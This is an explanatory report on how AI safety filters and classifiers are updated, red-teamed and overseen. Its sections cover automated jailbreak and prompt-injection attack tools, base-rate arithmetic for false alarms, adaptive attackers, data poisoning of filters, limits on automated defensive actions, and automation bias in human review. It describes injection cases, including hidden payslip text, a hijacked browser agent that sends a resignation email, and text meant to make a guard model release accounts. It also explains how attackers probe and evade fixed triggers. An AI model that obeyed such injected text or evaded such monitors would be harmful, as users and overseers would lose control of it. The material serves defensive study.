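The defence they update most often is a filter, or classifier. This is a program, often a small language model, that reads the main model's inputs or outputs and scores how likely they are to be harmful. The system blocks anything that scores above a threshold. Filters guard against prompt injection, such as the white text on the payslip, and against jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who words a request so that the model gives an answer its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon.

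### One round of updates

Suppose the lender runs a filter on every document that customers upload to its chat assistant. One round of updating has seven steps.

1. Collect examples. Software stores the uploads that scored high, complaints from customers whose uploads it blocked, and attacks that red-teamers got through. People decide which customer documents the lender may keep for this purpose, and for how long.
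2. Label them as attacks or harmless. A language model can label thousands in an hour, but someone has to write the definition it applies. Some payroll software might print an invisible note telling archive systems to keep the page for ten years. The note is a hidden instruction, yet nobody is attacking anyone.
3. Change the defence. A script can retrain the filter, add a rule or move the threshold. People choose among these, or choose something outside the filter, such as removing the assistant's permission to change addresses. They also decide how many legitimate uploads the lender is willing to block.
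4. Test for regressions, meaning things that worked before the change and no longer do. A program runs the old and new filters on the same stored attacks and harmless uploads and lists the differences. The new filter might catch forty more attacks but block every payslip from one large employer. Someone has to say whether that is an improvement.
5. Release to a small share of users. Engineers often begin with a shadow run, in which the new filter scores live traffic but blocks nothing, and then switch it on for perhaps 1% of customers. Software splits the traffic. People decide when the filter is ready.
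6. Watch. Software tracks blocked uploads, complaints and delays, but it can't count attacks that nobody noticed. A quiet week may mean that the filter works or that it misses everything, so people have to decide how long to wait and what else to check.
7. Extend the release or roll it back. Software can restore the old version when a number crosses a limit, such as twice the usual share of blocked uploads. People set the limit and handle the cases where the numbers point in different directions.

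Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines harm for step 2 in plain-language rules. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this "constitution", under which Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly restricted chemicals. Software generates artificial conversations from the rules and trains the filter on them. People can change what counts as harm by editing a rule and retraining the filter.

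In December 2025, OpenAI completed a full round of testing and updating for ChatGPT Atlas, a browser whose agent reads pages, clicks and types for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent by rewarding it for attacks that worked. The attacking model could try each attack in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning and revise the attack before finalising it. In one demonstration, the agent was supposed to write an out-of-office reply, but the attack made it send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

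OpenAI retrained the agent against the new attacks and shipped it to every Atlas user. The attacker had also found strategies that appeared in neither the company's human testing nor outside reports. OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the update, so it is hard to judge how much safer the browser became.

### Automated red teaming

Red-teamers traditionally choose each attack, write code to run it and read the results. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, May 2026) describes an agent that does most of this work. A person describes the goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses from more than 45 kinds of attack, writes and runs the code, scores the responses and sorts the findings by severity.

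The researchers tested the agent on Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, with 68 goals the model should have refused to help with. In about three hours, the agent ran 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 tries, without anyone writing code. Dheekonda and colleagues say such work used to take weeks, but they did not time a human team on the same job. They expect a full assessment, with more kinds of attack and harm, to take days. All three researchers work for Dreadnode, which makes the tool.

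The reported success rate of 85% matches 573 findings divided by 674 attacks. But only 401 attacks fully succeeded and 20 partly succeeded, while the model refused the other 253. The remaining 152 findings had low severity and apparently came from attacks the model refused. Without those findings, the success rate is 62%. Both rates are bad for Llama Scout, but anyone comparing two models needs to know which rate the vendor is quoting.

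The same language model wrote the attacks and judged whether each one had worked. Dheekonda and colleagues warn that language-model judges can invent findings or overstate their severity, for example by scoring an answer full of safety disclaimers as a complete success. Human reviewers can therefore change a finding's type (jailbreak, partial, refusal or error), adjust its severity and record their reasons, after which the software recalculates the totals. The researchers don't say how many findings reviewers changed, so the study gives no error rate for the judge. They also didn't compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's.

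In July, OpenAI announced a more powerful attacker, a model that looks for weaknesses before wider deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how the model learned through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve by competing. According to *OpenAI Details GPT-Red*, a republished news summary, it scored 84% on prompt injection, against 13% for human red-teamers. Training GPT-5.6 against it cut failures on the hardest benchmark to a sixth of their previous level. The company still needs people to test attacks that use images or develop over several turns. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* that the company is keeping GPT-Red in-house because it works too well to release.

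The same summary reports that GPT-5.6 failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. That is impressive, but GPT-5.6 trained with GPT-Red, and a different attacker may do better.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a November experiment in which researchers from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH used two published tools to attack the same small model on 560 practice tasks. For each tool, they retrained a copy of the model on that tool's successful attacks. They then tried three new attacks on both copies.

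| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Worst result after retraining | 19 of 40 tasks hijacked | 11 of 40 tasks hijacked |

The tool that found more attacks produced the weaker defence. The gap of eight tasks could be partly luck, and the researchers had picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups. Their explanation is that a tool that finds a successful trick tends to keep rewording it. Training on thousands of rewordings protects the model against only a few techniques. If a vendor tells the lender that its model has survived 7,000 attacks, the lender should ask how many different techniques those attacks used.

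The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, gives its attack tool an extra reward for finding a new technique. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. This matters because an agent can score well on security by abandoning every task that involves suspicious data. The hardened model finished 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86% before. Jiang and colleagues recommend always reporting performance on ordinary inputs alongside performance under attack. The lender could apply the same rule in its regression tests.

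### What a working filter blocks and costs

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for a filter on live traffic. The first generation of the filter reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that refusals on 5,000 ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant.

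Testers later found attacks that looked harmless when the filters judged a user's messages and the model's answers separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore built filters that read the two together, and looked for ways to reduce the computation they needed. In the final version, a "probe" scores each conversation using internal numbers that Claude already computes as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. The probe passes suspicious conversations to a small language model, which also scores them, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic. That many false alarms are acceptable because the probe doesn't block anyone by itself.

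| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate filters | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole conversation | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a filter | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a serious breach if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. Stricter cut-offs would have produced different rates.

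The best-supported result is the saving in cost, since the final system adds only about 1% to the cost of running the model. The evidence on security is weaker because it rests on a single serious breach in about 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, testers would have expected about 3.7 breaches, but if attempts were independent, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The new system is probably more secure, but it is hard to say by how much.

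Anthropic says that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% came from the small 2025 sample. The version of the older design in the table refused 0.073% of queries, which suggests a drop of about a third. The 0.05% comes from a month-long shadow run on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic. It is the share of all queries the system would have refused, including any real attacks, so the false-positive rate on that traffic was at most about 0.05%.

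Moving the threshold can make refusals rarer or attacks harder. For most comparisons, the researchers set it so that a filter would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. A fixed rate makes designs easy to compare, but no experiment can show that 0.1% is the right amount of inconvenience. The lender might accept a higher refusal rate for changes of address and a much lower one for questions about opening hours.

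### Why most flags are false alarms

Small differences in the false-positive rate matter because attacks are rare. If a service receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are attacks, a filter that detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests will catch about 95 attacks a day and flag about 5,000 harmless requests.

```
true flags   = 95%  of     100 =    95
false flags  = 0.5% of 999,900 = 5,000 (rounded)
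share real   = 95 / (95 + 5,000) = 1.9%
```

More than 98% of flags are false alarms, even though the filter classifies 99.5% of all requests correctly. Harmless requests outnumber attacks by almost 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate on them produces far more false alarms than there are attacks. The next table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Case | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
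|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Filter detects every attack | 100 | 5,000 | 2.0% |
| False positives fall to 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| Attacks rise to 10,000 a day | 9,500 | 4,950 | 66% |

Cutting false positives tenfold makes a flag about eight times as likely to be real, whereas catching every attack barely improves those odds. For half of all flags to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 10,500. The last row shows that a much larger share of the same filter's flags are real during a large attack, so a vendor's precision figure means little without the share of attacks in the test data.

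The same proportions apply to a smaller organisation. If the lender's assistant handles 10,000 messages a day and one is an attack, the filter will raise about 50 false alarms for each real one. The lender could respond to a flag by phoning the customer before changing an address, which would take an honest customer a few minutes. With so many false alarms, it would be harder to justify refusing the request, and harder still to justify locking the account.

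By the same calculation, if software labelled every flagged request an attack, about 98% of those labels would be wrong, and retraining on them would teach the filter to block more harmless requests. The labels have to come from another source, such as a person, a confirmed fraud case or a slower and better model.

In the starting case, five attacks a day get through among nearly 995,000 unflagged requests, so a reviewer checking at random would have to read about 200,000 requests on average to find one. Red-teamers avoid this search by making their own attacks, which lets them count exactly how many of those the filter missed.

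### Attackers who adapt

A red team's results can still mislead if they come from a fixed test. Suppose the lender tests its filter on 1,000 old attacks and the filter blocks 990, for a score of 99%. An attacker who discovers one of the ten that work will use it repeatedly, so the filter will block almost none of that person's attempts. The score doesn't reflect this because the test gives every attack the same weight.

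Retraining makes the fixed test less informative. Once the developers have trained on the 1,000 attacks, or adjusted the filter until it passes, a high score shows mainly that the filter blocks those attacks and similar ones. The score can rise with every round while security against new kinds of attack stays the same. OpenAI reports that its latest models have already saturated the common robustness tests, meaning that their scores are too high to distinguish between the models.

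The PIPETTE experiment shows the difference an adaptive attacker can make. Ready-made attacks against the hardened agents succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average. Attackers that could see the result of each attempt and revise it, over around 250 tries, broke up to 10% of tasks. Zorz makes clear that the two results aren't directly comparable, because the adaptive attackers worked on the 40 known weak spots, while the ready-made attacks ran on a public set of everyday tasks. The weak spots account for some of the gap.

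Anthropic's tests of a single system had a similar outcome. Participants in its bug bounty programme found no attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions from a system combining a small filter with a larger one. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find such attacks, but needed substantial effort and automated tools. Both groups faced the same filters, so the result depended on the attackers and their resources.

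For this reason, the time an attacker needs is often more useful than a percentage. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers took an average of 27 hours to find attacks on the older design that answered all eight questions, and 100 hours to find the only one that did so on the single-filter design. The lender could use figures like these directly. A defence that takes a skilled attacker 30 hours to break may be adequate if the prize is one customer's address, but not if the same attack then works on every account.

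The lender can get a more reliable estimate of how well the filter resists attacks by testing it with a separate group of attackers, human or automated, whose findings it never uses for training. It should let them see the filter's responses and try again, because real attackers will do the same. The result will still apply only to attackers with similar skill, time and access.

### When the update does the damage

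The people who send traffic to a filter also supply many of its future training examples, and some of them are attackers. They can try to get harmful material labelled as harmless, so that the next version lets it through, or make harmless material look like an attack, so that the next version blocks honest users. Both are forms of data poisoning. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the spam filter SpamBayes useless.

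Automation makes this easier if no person looks at the labels. Suppose the lender's software labels an upload as harmless whenever the customer complains about the block. This rule works well for honest customers, but a fraud ring could also complain and have its own uploads labelled harmless. The lender could limit how many examples it accepts from one source, have someone check a sample, and test every new version on a set of examples that no customer can influence. A person should also review any update that makes the filter more lenient towards something it used to block.

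An update can do even more harm with no attacker involved. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to its Falcon software, which runs deep inside Windows and looks for intrusions. The update contained new detection data but no new program code. It required the software to compare 21 values when the software had only 20, so the program read past the end of the list and crashed the computer. A bug in CrowdStrike's automatic validator kept it from catching the mismatch.

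CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, it had crashed 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Many of the machines could not start properly, so they couldn't download the corrected file, and technicians had to repair them by hand. An automatic rollback therefore needs to work even when the update has stopped the machine from starting properly.

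At the time, CrowdStrike released new program code in stages but sent detection data to everyone at once, because defenders want protection against a new attack within minutes. It later began releasing detection data in stages too. If it had first sent the faulty file to 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped the release there.

Staging an update leaves the other 99% without the new protection while engineers watch the first group. The lender could reasonably wait a day before extending a routine filter update. If the white-text attack is emptying accounts that afternoon, a day is too long, and someone has to weigh the known losses against the chance that a hurried update blocks every customer. Software can enforce a waiting period, but people have to decide how long it is and who may shorten it.

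### Holding back a release

Deciding whether to release a new model involves a similar weighing, with more at stake. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers (Amodei, 2026). The classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

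Anthropic's researchers had described their classifiers as "production-grade" in January. The November statement may concern other filters, such as those against hacking, but a filter that is good enough for one model can also be too weak for the next. In the calculation above, five attacks a day get through. They do little harm if the model can only repeat what a search engine would find, but five may be far too many if it can guide someone through breaking into a hospital's network, even though the detection rate is still 95%.

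The update loop can measure that rate and perhaps improve it, but it can't determine how much harm from a missed attack is tolerable, or how much revenue a company should give up to avoid it. Amodei called the delays costly and said that Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. The passage gives no figure for the standard the classifiers have to meet, so when the hold ends, outsiders will have to trust the company that they met it.

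## When an automated defence may act without approval

The people in charge of a running system have to decide beforehand whether software may respond to a reported attack before anyone has looked at the alert, because they may have only minutes to act. Anthropic, by contrast, could take weeks to decide whether to release a model. An automatic response saves time, but many alerts are false, and a person may know of a harmless explanation, such as a colleague moving thousands of files that night.

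### The PHP emergency

About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, traces PHP's security emergency of October 2026 to two bugs that researchers found in 2024 and nobody fixed, because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026, a team at the security company Calif used AI to build working attacks. The bugs, nicknamed PHP2Shell, let an attacker run commands on someone else's server without logging in. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before releasing them to everyone on 21 October.

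News of critical PHP vulnerabilities leaked a day before the scheduled patch, as Poireault reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (2026). Some attackers seem to have known even earlier. The first exploitation attempts came on 17 October, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026). Most website owners were therefore exposed for at least a day to flaws they had no patch for.

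Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the number grew to tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours and millions by the following day, and nobody could have approved a response to each one.

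Cloudflare (2026) switched on firewall rules against the attacks before the public announcement and applied them by default. EconoTimes' *Cloudflare Enabled PHP Firewall Protections Before Oct. 21 Fixes* (2026) gives the time as 03:02 UTC on 21 October. Cloudflare's staff presumably made that decision, but its customers did not have to approve anything to be protected.

Other organisations, including banks, airlines, railways and government agencies from Japan to Finland, shut down online services while they patched, according to Evertiq's *Websites taken offline worldwide as operators rush to patch PHP flaws* (2026). InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that many operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all and how to tell that the fix had been installed, so a good inventory would have helped them more than faster software.

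By the afternoon of 26 October, nobody had seen the mass exploitation that many feared, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. One network of decoy servers had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests, and a researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoys he had deliberately made easy to break into. Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking an attack on a European government agency to the flaws. Sophos had also retracted a report of a successful attack, as Greig noted in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (2026).

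Some attacks had worked by then. On 29 October, Greig (2026) reported in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that one security company had counted at least six successful exploitations. Another company, Dream, had found 24 compromised firewalls, most of them attacked on 23 and 24 October, when the public reports were reassuring.

In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The quiet outcome doesn't settle the question. Mass attacks may have failed because the flaws were hard to exploit, or because hosts patched and filtered early. Whittaker credits both luck and the coordinated release of the fixes. Cloudflare's filter was a good choice either way, because blocking requests that match a known attack causes little disruption. Closing a bank's website is much harder to justify unless serious harm is likely.

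### A rule for one alert

To make that comparison exact, let p be the probability that an alert is real. Let D be the damage the organisation avoids by acting immediately instead of waiting for a person to review the alert, and let C be the loss from acting on a false alert. D excludes damage that a later response would also prevent.

```
expected gain from acting now = p * D - (1 - p) * C

the gain is positive if   p * D > (1 - p) * C
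that is, if               p > C / (C + D)
```

Suppose a detector reports on a Friday evening that somebody is copying the lender's credit model by submitting fake applications. Nobody will review the alert until Monday, and letting the copying continue until then would add €200,000 to the damage. (All the figures are invented.) Software could limit applications from the suspicious source, which would turn away €20,000 of honest business if the alert were false. It could also switch off credit scoring, which would stop lending for the weekend and cost €2,000,000. The table also covers a much smaller case, an alert about hidden text in one customer's upload.

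| Response | Cost of a mistake (C) | Damage avoided (D) | Act alone if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one customer's session with the assistant | €20 | €2,000 | 1% |
| Limit applications from one source | €20,000 | €200,000 | 9% |
| Switch off credit scoring | €2,000,000 | €200,000 | 91% |

About 2% of the assistant's flags are real attacks, by the calculation in the previous section. The software should still pause flagged sessions without approval, because on a typical day this would annoy 50 honest customers, at a cost of €1,000, but usually stop one attack that would have cost €2,000. Switching off credit scoring automatically would be justified only if the flags were right 91% of the time. Few detectors of rare attacks are that accurate, so a person should make that decision.

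The threshold also depends on whether anyone can undo the action. Suppose the lender has an on-call analyst review alerts within one hour instead of 60 hours, and that damage builds up at a constant rate. D for the copied model falls from €200,000 to about €3,300. If the alert was false, the analyst lifts the limit on applications after an hour, so C falls in the same proportion, to about €330, and the threshold stays at 9%. Suppose instead that the software permanently deletes suspicious loan records. If the alert was false, the deletion costs €20,000 however soon the analyst finds the mistake, so the threshold rises to 86%.

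Quick review therefore removes most of the reason to automate irreversible actions but barely changes the case for automating reversible ones, although less money is at stake.

### What the rule leaves out

A detector's score can't be used as p in the rule, because p also depends on how common attacks are at the time. If the lender thinks p is between 2% and 20%, a threshold of 9% doesn't settle whether the software should act. Experts also had trouble estimating the risk from PHP2Shell. The vice-president of Germany's cybersecurity agency said that before the release the agency had expected attackers to move much faster than they did. A cautious lender could let software act alone only when the action is worthwhile even at the lowest plausible p, as pausing a session is.

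C is also easy to set too low, because people outside the organisation bear some of it. An applicant who needs a loan by Saturday to secure a flat loses more from a delay than the lender loses in interest. If counting honest applicants' losses raises C for the limit on applications from €20,000 to €40,000, the threshold rises from 9% to 17%.

Treating each alert separately also leaves out the extra cost of pausing many customers at once. If a payroll company starts printing an invisible archiving note on every payslip, the filter may pause thousands of customers in one morning. One pause costs €20 because the customer can phone the call centre, but the call centre can't answer thousands of customers at the same time.

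Some attackers will want the defence to respond. Someone who wants to stop the lender's business could send obvious copying attempts and wait for the software to switch off credit scoring. The alert would be genuine, so p would be close to 1 and the shutdown would satisfy the rule. But the estimate of D would be too high, because stopping a fake copying attempt avoids no damage. Attackers can also learn a fixed trigger by testing it, then stay below it or set it off on purpose.

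### Limits borrowed from self-driving cars

Two designs from October 2026 address some of these problems by restricting in advance what the software may do. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) borrows the idea of an operational design domain from the regulation of self-driving cars. A car's domain is the set of conditions in which it may drive itself, such as on motorways in dry weather. SecODD sets four similar kinds of limit for software that defends a network, and an action must satisfy all four.

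| Limit | Example of what the software may do alone | Example of what it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Act on test machines and test accounts | Act on customer-facing services or live access roles |
| Time | Act during supervised normal operation | Act during maintenance, migrations or new releases |
| Data | Touch public or internal data | Touch sensitive personal data or trade secrets |
| Response | Raise an alert, slow traffic, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across the whole organisation |

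An exception clause can temporarily widen the limits on what the software may do without approval. For example, it might let the software isolate a live server if there are strong signs of ransomware and a recent check found the system in a trustworthy state.

The software is always in one of four states. In the advisory state, it proposes actions and a person decides. In the reversible state, it acts alone but must be able to undo the action within a set time. In the high-impact state, it takes serious actions that people authorised in advance and review afterwards. In the halt state, it stops and gives up most of its permissions. Two people must approve any high-impact action that affects identities, customer-facing systems or policies that several organisations share.

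SecODD also makes oversight and rollback measurable. The organisation estimates the chance that a qualified person could override an action in time, using records of how quickly staff answered earlier alerts and whether the override worked. It rehearses each rollback, and if a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the software loses its authority until it passes a new test. This improves on simply labelling an action "reversible".

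Software can apply these limits much more easily than an estimate of p, because it can look up the date and which machine an action affects. But the limits sort actions by type rather than by the cost of a mistake. The example limits would forbid the lender's software from pausing one customer's session, because the assistant is customer-facing and handles personal data, even though a mistaken pause costs only €20. Each organisation writes its own limits, so the lender could allow the pause, but it would first have to work out C for each action.

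Kang and colleagues reasoned through two invented failures and marked which requirements each would pass. They did not run the design on a real or simulated network.

In one case, software sees files being renamed in bulk on an important server, mistakes this for ransomware and disconnects the server, so customers lose a service. The renaming came from an approved migration. The logging, human override and rollback all pass the audit, but the operating limits fail because nobody had added the migration to them. Kang and colleagues suggest falling back to the advisory state whenever information about planned changes is missing, and requiring two independent signs of ransomware. They class the case as reversible, although the software also froze an account that an important server depended on, and they give that same action as an example of high impact. A small lender is likely to have similar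 trouble deciding which class an action belongs in.

In the other failure, clocks drift apart during maintenance, so employees' one-time login codes stop working. The software wrongly classifies the failed logins as an attack and revokes everyone's credentials. Kang and colleagues would remove that power from the software altogether and have it slow logins or ask for extra proof of identity instead. They also propose a safe harbour for organisations that can show they took due care.

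### A catalogue of permitted actions

*Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) presents a defence for factories, where blocking the wrong message can halt production. A program continually estimates which machines an attacker may have taken over by combining signs that mean little alone, such as a login at an odd hour followed by activity on a workstation with no maintenance due. A policy trained by trial and error in simulation then proposes an action, and a separate "safety shield" determines whether it may go ahead.

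```
if shield.allows(proposed_action):
    carry_out(proposed_action)
else:
    carry_out(fallback)    # do nothing, or only log more
```

Training penalises the policy for unsafe actions, but the trained policy may still propose one if the estimated benefit is large enough. The shield blocks such actions whatever their estimated benefit. Ghanem wants the shield to be simpler and more cautious than the policy, so that people can verify it independently.

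The policy can choose only from a catalogue of actions that people write beforehand. Each entry lists the machines affected, the benefit, the side effects, the approval required, the longest permitted duration, how to undo the action and what to record. Extra logging on one named gateway for 30 minutes would qualify, but "block suspicious traffic" is too vague because it doesn't specify which traffic, for how long or on whose authority. The lender's entry might look like this.

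```
action:       stop the assistant changing settings
applies to:   one customer's account
benefit:      hidden instructions cannot change an address
side effect:  the customer has to phone to make a change
approval:     none for the first 200 accounts in a day
maximum:      24 hours, unless an analyst renews it
rollback:     restore the permission (tested monthly)
record:       the upload, the filter's score, both times
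```

The cap of 200 accounts, which is an addition to Ghanem's fields, would limit the damage from the payroll company's invisible notes. The 24-hour time limit would free an honest customer even if every analyst were away. But an attacker could exploit the time limit by waiting 24 hours, or the cap by triggering 200 false alarms and then attacking another account.

Ghanem tested the design in a simulated factory with 74 devices, over 1,000 attack episodes. The attacker stole an engineer's password with a convincing email and tried to reprogram a machine controller. Static defences do not change during an attack, while threshold rules respond whenever a single signal passes a set level.

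| Defence | Attacks that reached the machinery | Average time to containment | False positives per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing static controls | 24.7% | 310 minutes | 9 |
| Stronger static controls | 13.1% | 220 minutes | 13 |
| Threshold rules | 7.1% | 145 minutes | 22 |
| Ghanem's design | 3.3% | 90 minutes | 11 |

Halving the false positives matters most in practice, since operators tend to switch off defences that raise too many false alarms. But the simulation assumed reliable device data and a policy trained on attacks like those it would face, whereas a real attacker might do something the training never included.

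The results also provide little evidence about acting without approval. All four defences needed approval to block critical traffic, so Ghanem compared ways of choosing actions and did not test automatic actions against approved ones. Roughly two-thirds of the improvement in containment time came from detecting attacks sooner, with average detection time falling from 196 minutes to 51. A system that only warned people could have achieved some of that improvement.

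Nobody has yet tried the design in a working factory. Ghanem proposes starting in advisory mode and recording which recommendations operators accept. The software would then take only passive, easily reversed actions on its own, such as adding logging or placing decoy files. People would still have to approve anything that could interrupt production.

### When attackers take over the tool

Software that can lock accounts or cut off servers gives the same powers to anyone who takes it over. The attackers who stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 used one of the exchange's own AI tools. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that they also used a tampered developer tool.

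The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) describes an attack on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. In June, an employee on the team that manages Binance's wallets downloaded tampered software, and the company later replaced the computer and changed the credentials. In September, a second engineer downloaded malicious code after an interview for a job that didn't exist. On 20 October, the attackers used a compromised computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they moved 233.46 million of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five of the exchange's wallets in four minutes. Binance froze about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets.

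The attackers hijacked an internal AI tool that may not have been a security tool, so the theft is only an analogy for the capture of an automated defence. The transfer took four minutes, too little time for a reviewer to read an alert and stop it, which favours an automatic hold on unusually large withdrawals. But attackers who controlled the right systems might also have switched off the hold.

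Attackers have captured security equipment. *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (The Hacker News, 2026) says that, during the PHP emergency, Palo Alto Networks reported attacks on firewall management pages that owners had left open to the internet. On most of the 24 firewalls that Dream found, the intruders only installed a way back in. They went further on the two that interested them, which seemed to belong to a US government-affiliated network, and probably still had access to those two when Dream published its findings.

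A language model that guards the lender's assistant has an extra weakness because it must read the attackers' text. An attacker could use white text on a payslip to instruct the guard to release a paused account, or to pause everyone else's. The lender should therefore enforce the catalogue and the daily cap in ordinary code on a system that the guard can't change. Kang and colleagues apply the same principle to logs, which the defending software must not be able to rewrite, and to the off switch, which staff must be able to reach by at least two independent routes.

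## How well people catch the errors of automated systems

Many of the designs described so far rely on a person to confirm, correct or approve the software's work. This protects an organisation only if the person notices when the software is wrong, and researchers have measured how often people notice.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, will apply to the lender's credit model from December 2027. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider either builds them in or specifies them for the deployer to carry out. They must enable the overseers, as appropriate, to:

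- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

For remote biometric identification, two competent people must also confirm each match separately before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

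Under the AI Act's article on human oversight, overseers should know about automation bias, and a lender could argue that one slide in a training course meets that requirement. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a deployer that gives one analyst 140 alerts a day encourages hasty approval, whatever the provider's manual recommends. The word "effectively" in the article might support a demand for proof that oversight works, but the article doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch or how to test them.

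### Green's objection

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some require that a person be free to depart from its output, and some call for "meaningful" oversight.

Green argues first that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrode software that recommended releasing a defendant, but this typically made outcomes worse. He also argues that requiring human oversight still reassures legislators and the public, so agencies adopt flawed tools that they might otherwise have had to fix or abandon, and reviewers get blamed for the errors. He wants agencies to show evidence that their proposed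 form of oversight works, and win public approval, before they use the tool.

Defenders of human review can reply that much of this evidence concerns forecasts, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A judge can't look up the answer, but someone reviewing a compliance report can open the cited document. Well-designed review might therefore work much better for compliance than for sentencing. Green's proposal allows for this because he asks for evidence about each form of oversight, and some of that evidence now exists.

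### Checking a machine's verdict

Psychologists studied automation bias in aviation, medicine and the military long before language models. They distinguish errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine raised no alert, from errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice. Green notes that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey attributed it to how people divide their attention. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), their analysis also found the bias especially strong under heavy mental load.

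*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The evidence was weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, and several of the nine used crowdworkers with no stake in the result.

The best recent test in security is Bono's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), in which 167 professional security analysts each judged a queue of 25 reported emails. Bono randomly assigned them to work with or without Microsoft's phishing software. Those with the software saw its verdicts and could read its reasons. The software had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted two errors in each queue by reversing a verdict and attaching a plausible reason. The table shows how often each group judged an email wrongly.

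| Software's verdict | Verdict shown | No software |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 12% | 18% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Harmless", correct | 14% | 35% |
| "Harmless", wrong | 46% | 17% |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. Seeing a "harmless" verdict helped analysts when it was right, but made them almost three times as likely to miss an attack when it was wrong. These analysts had been told that about 5% of such verdicts were wrong, which was the true share in their queues.

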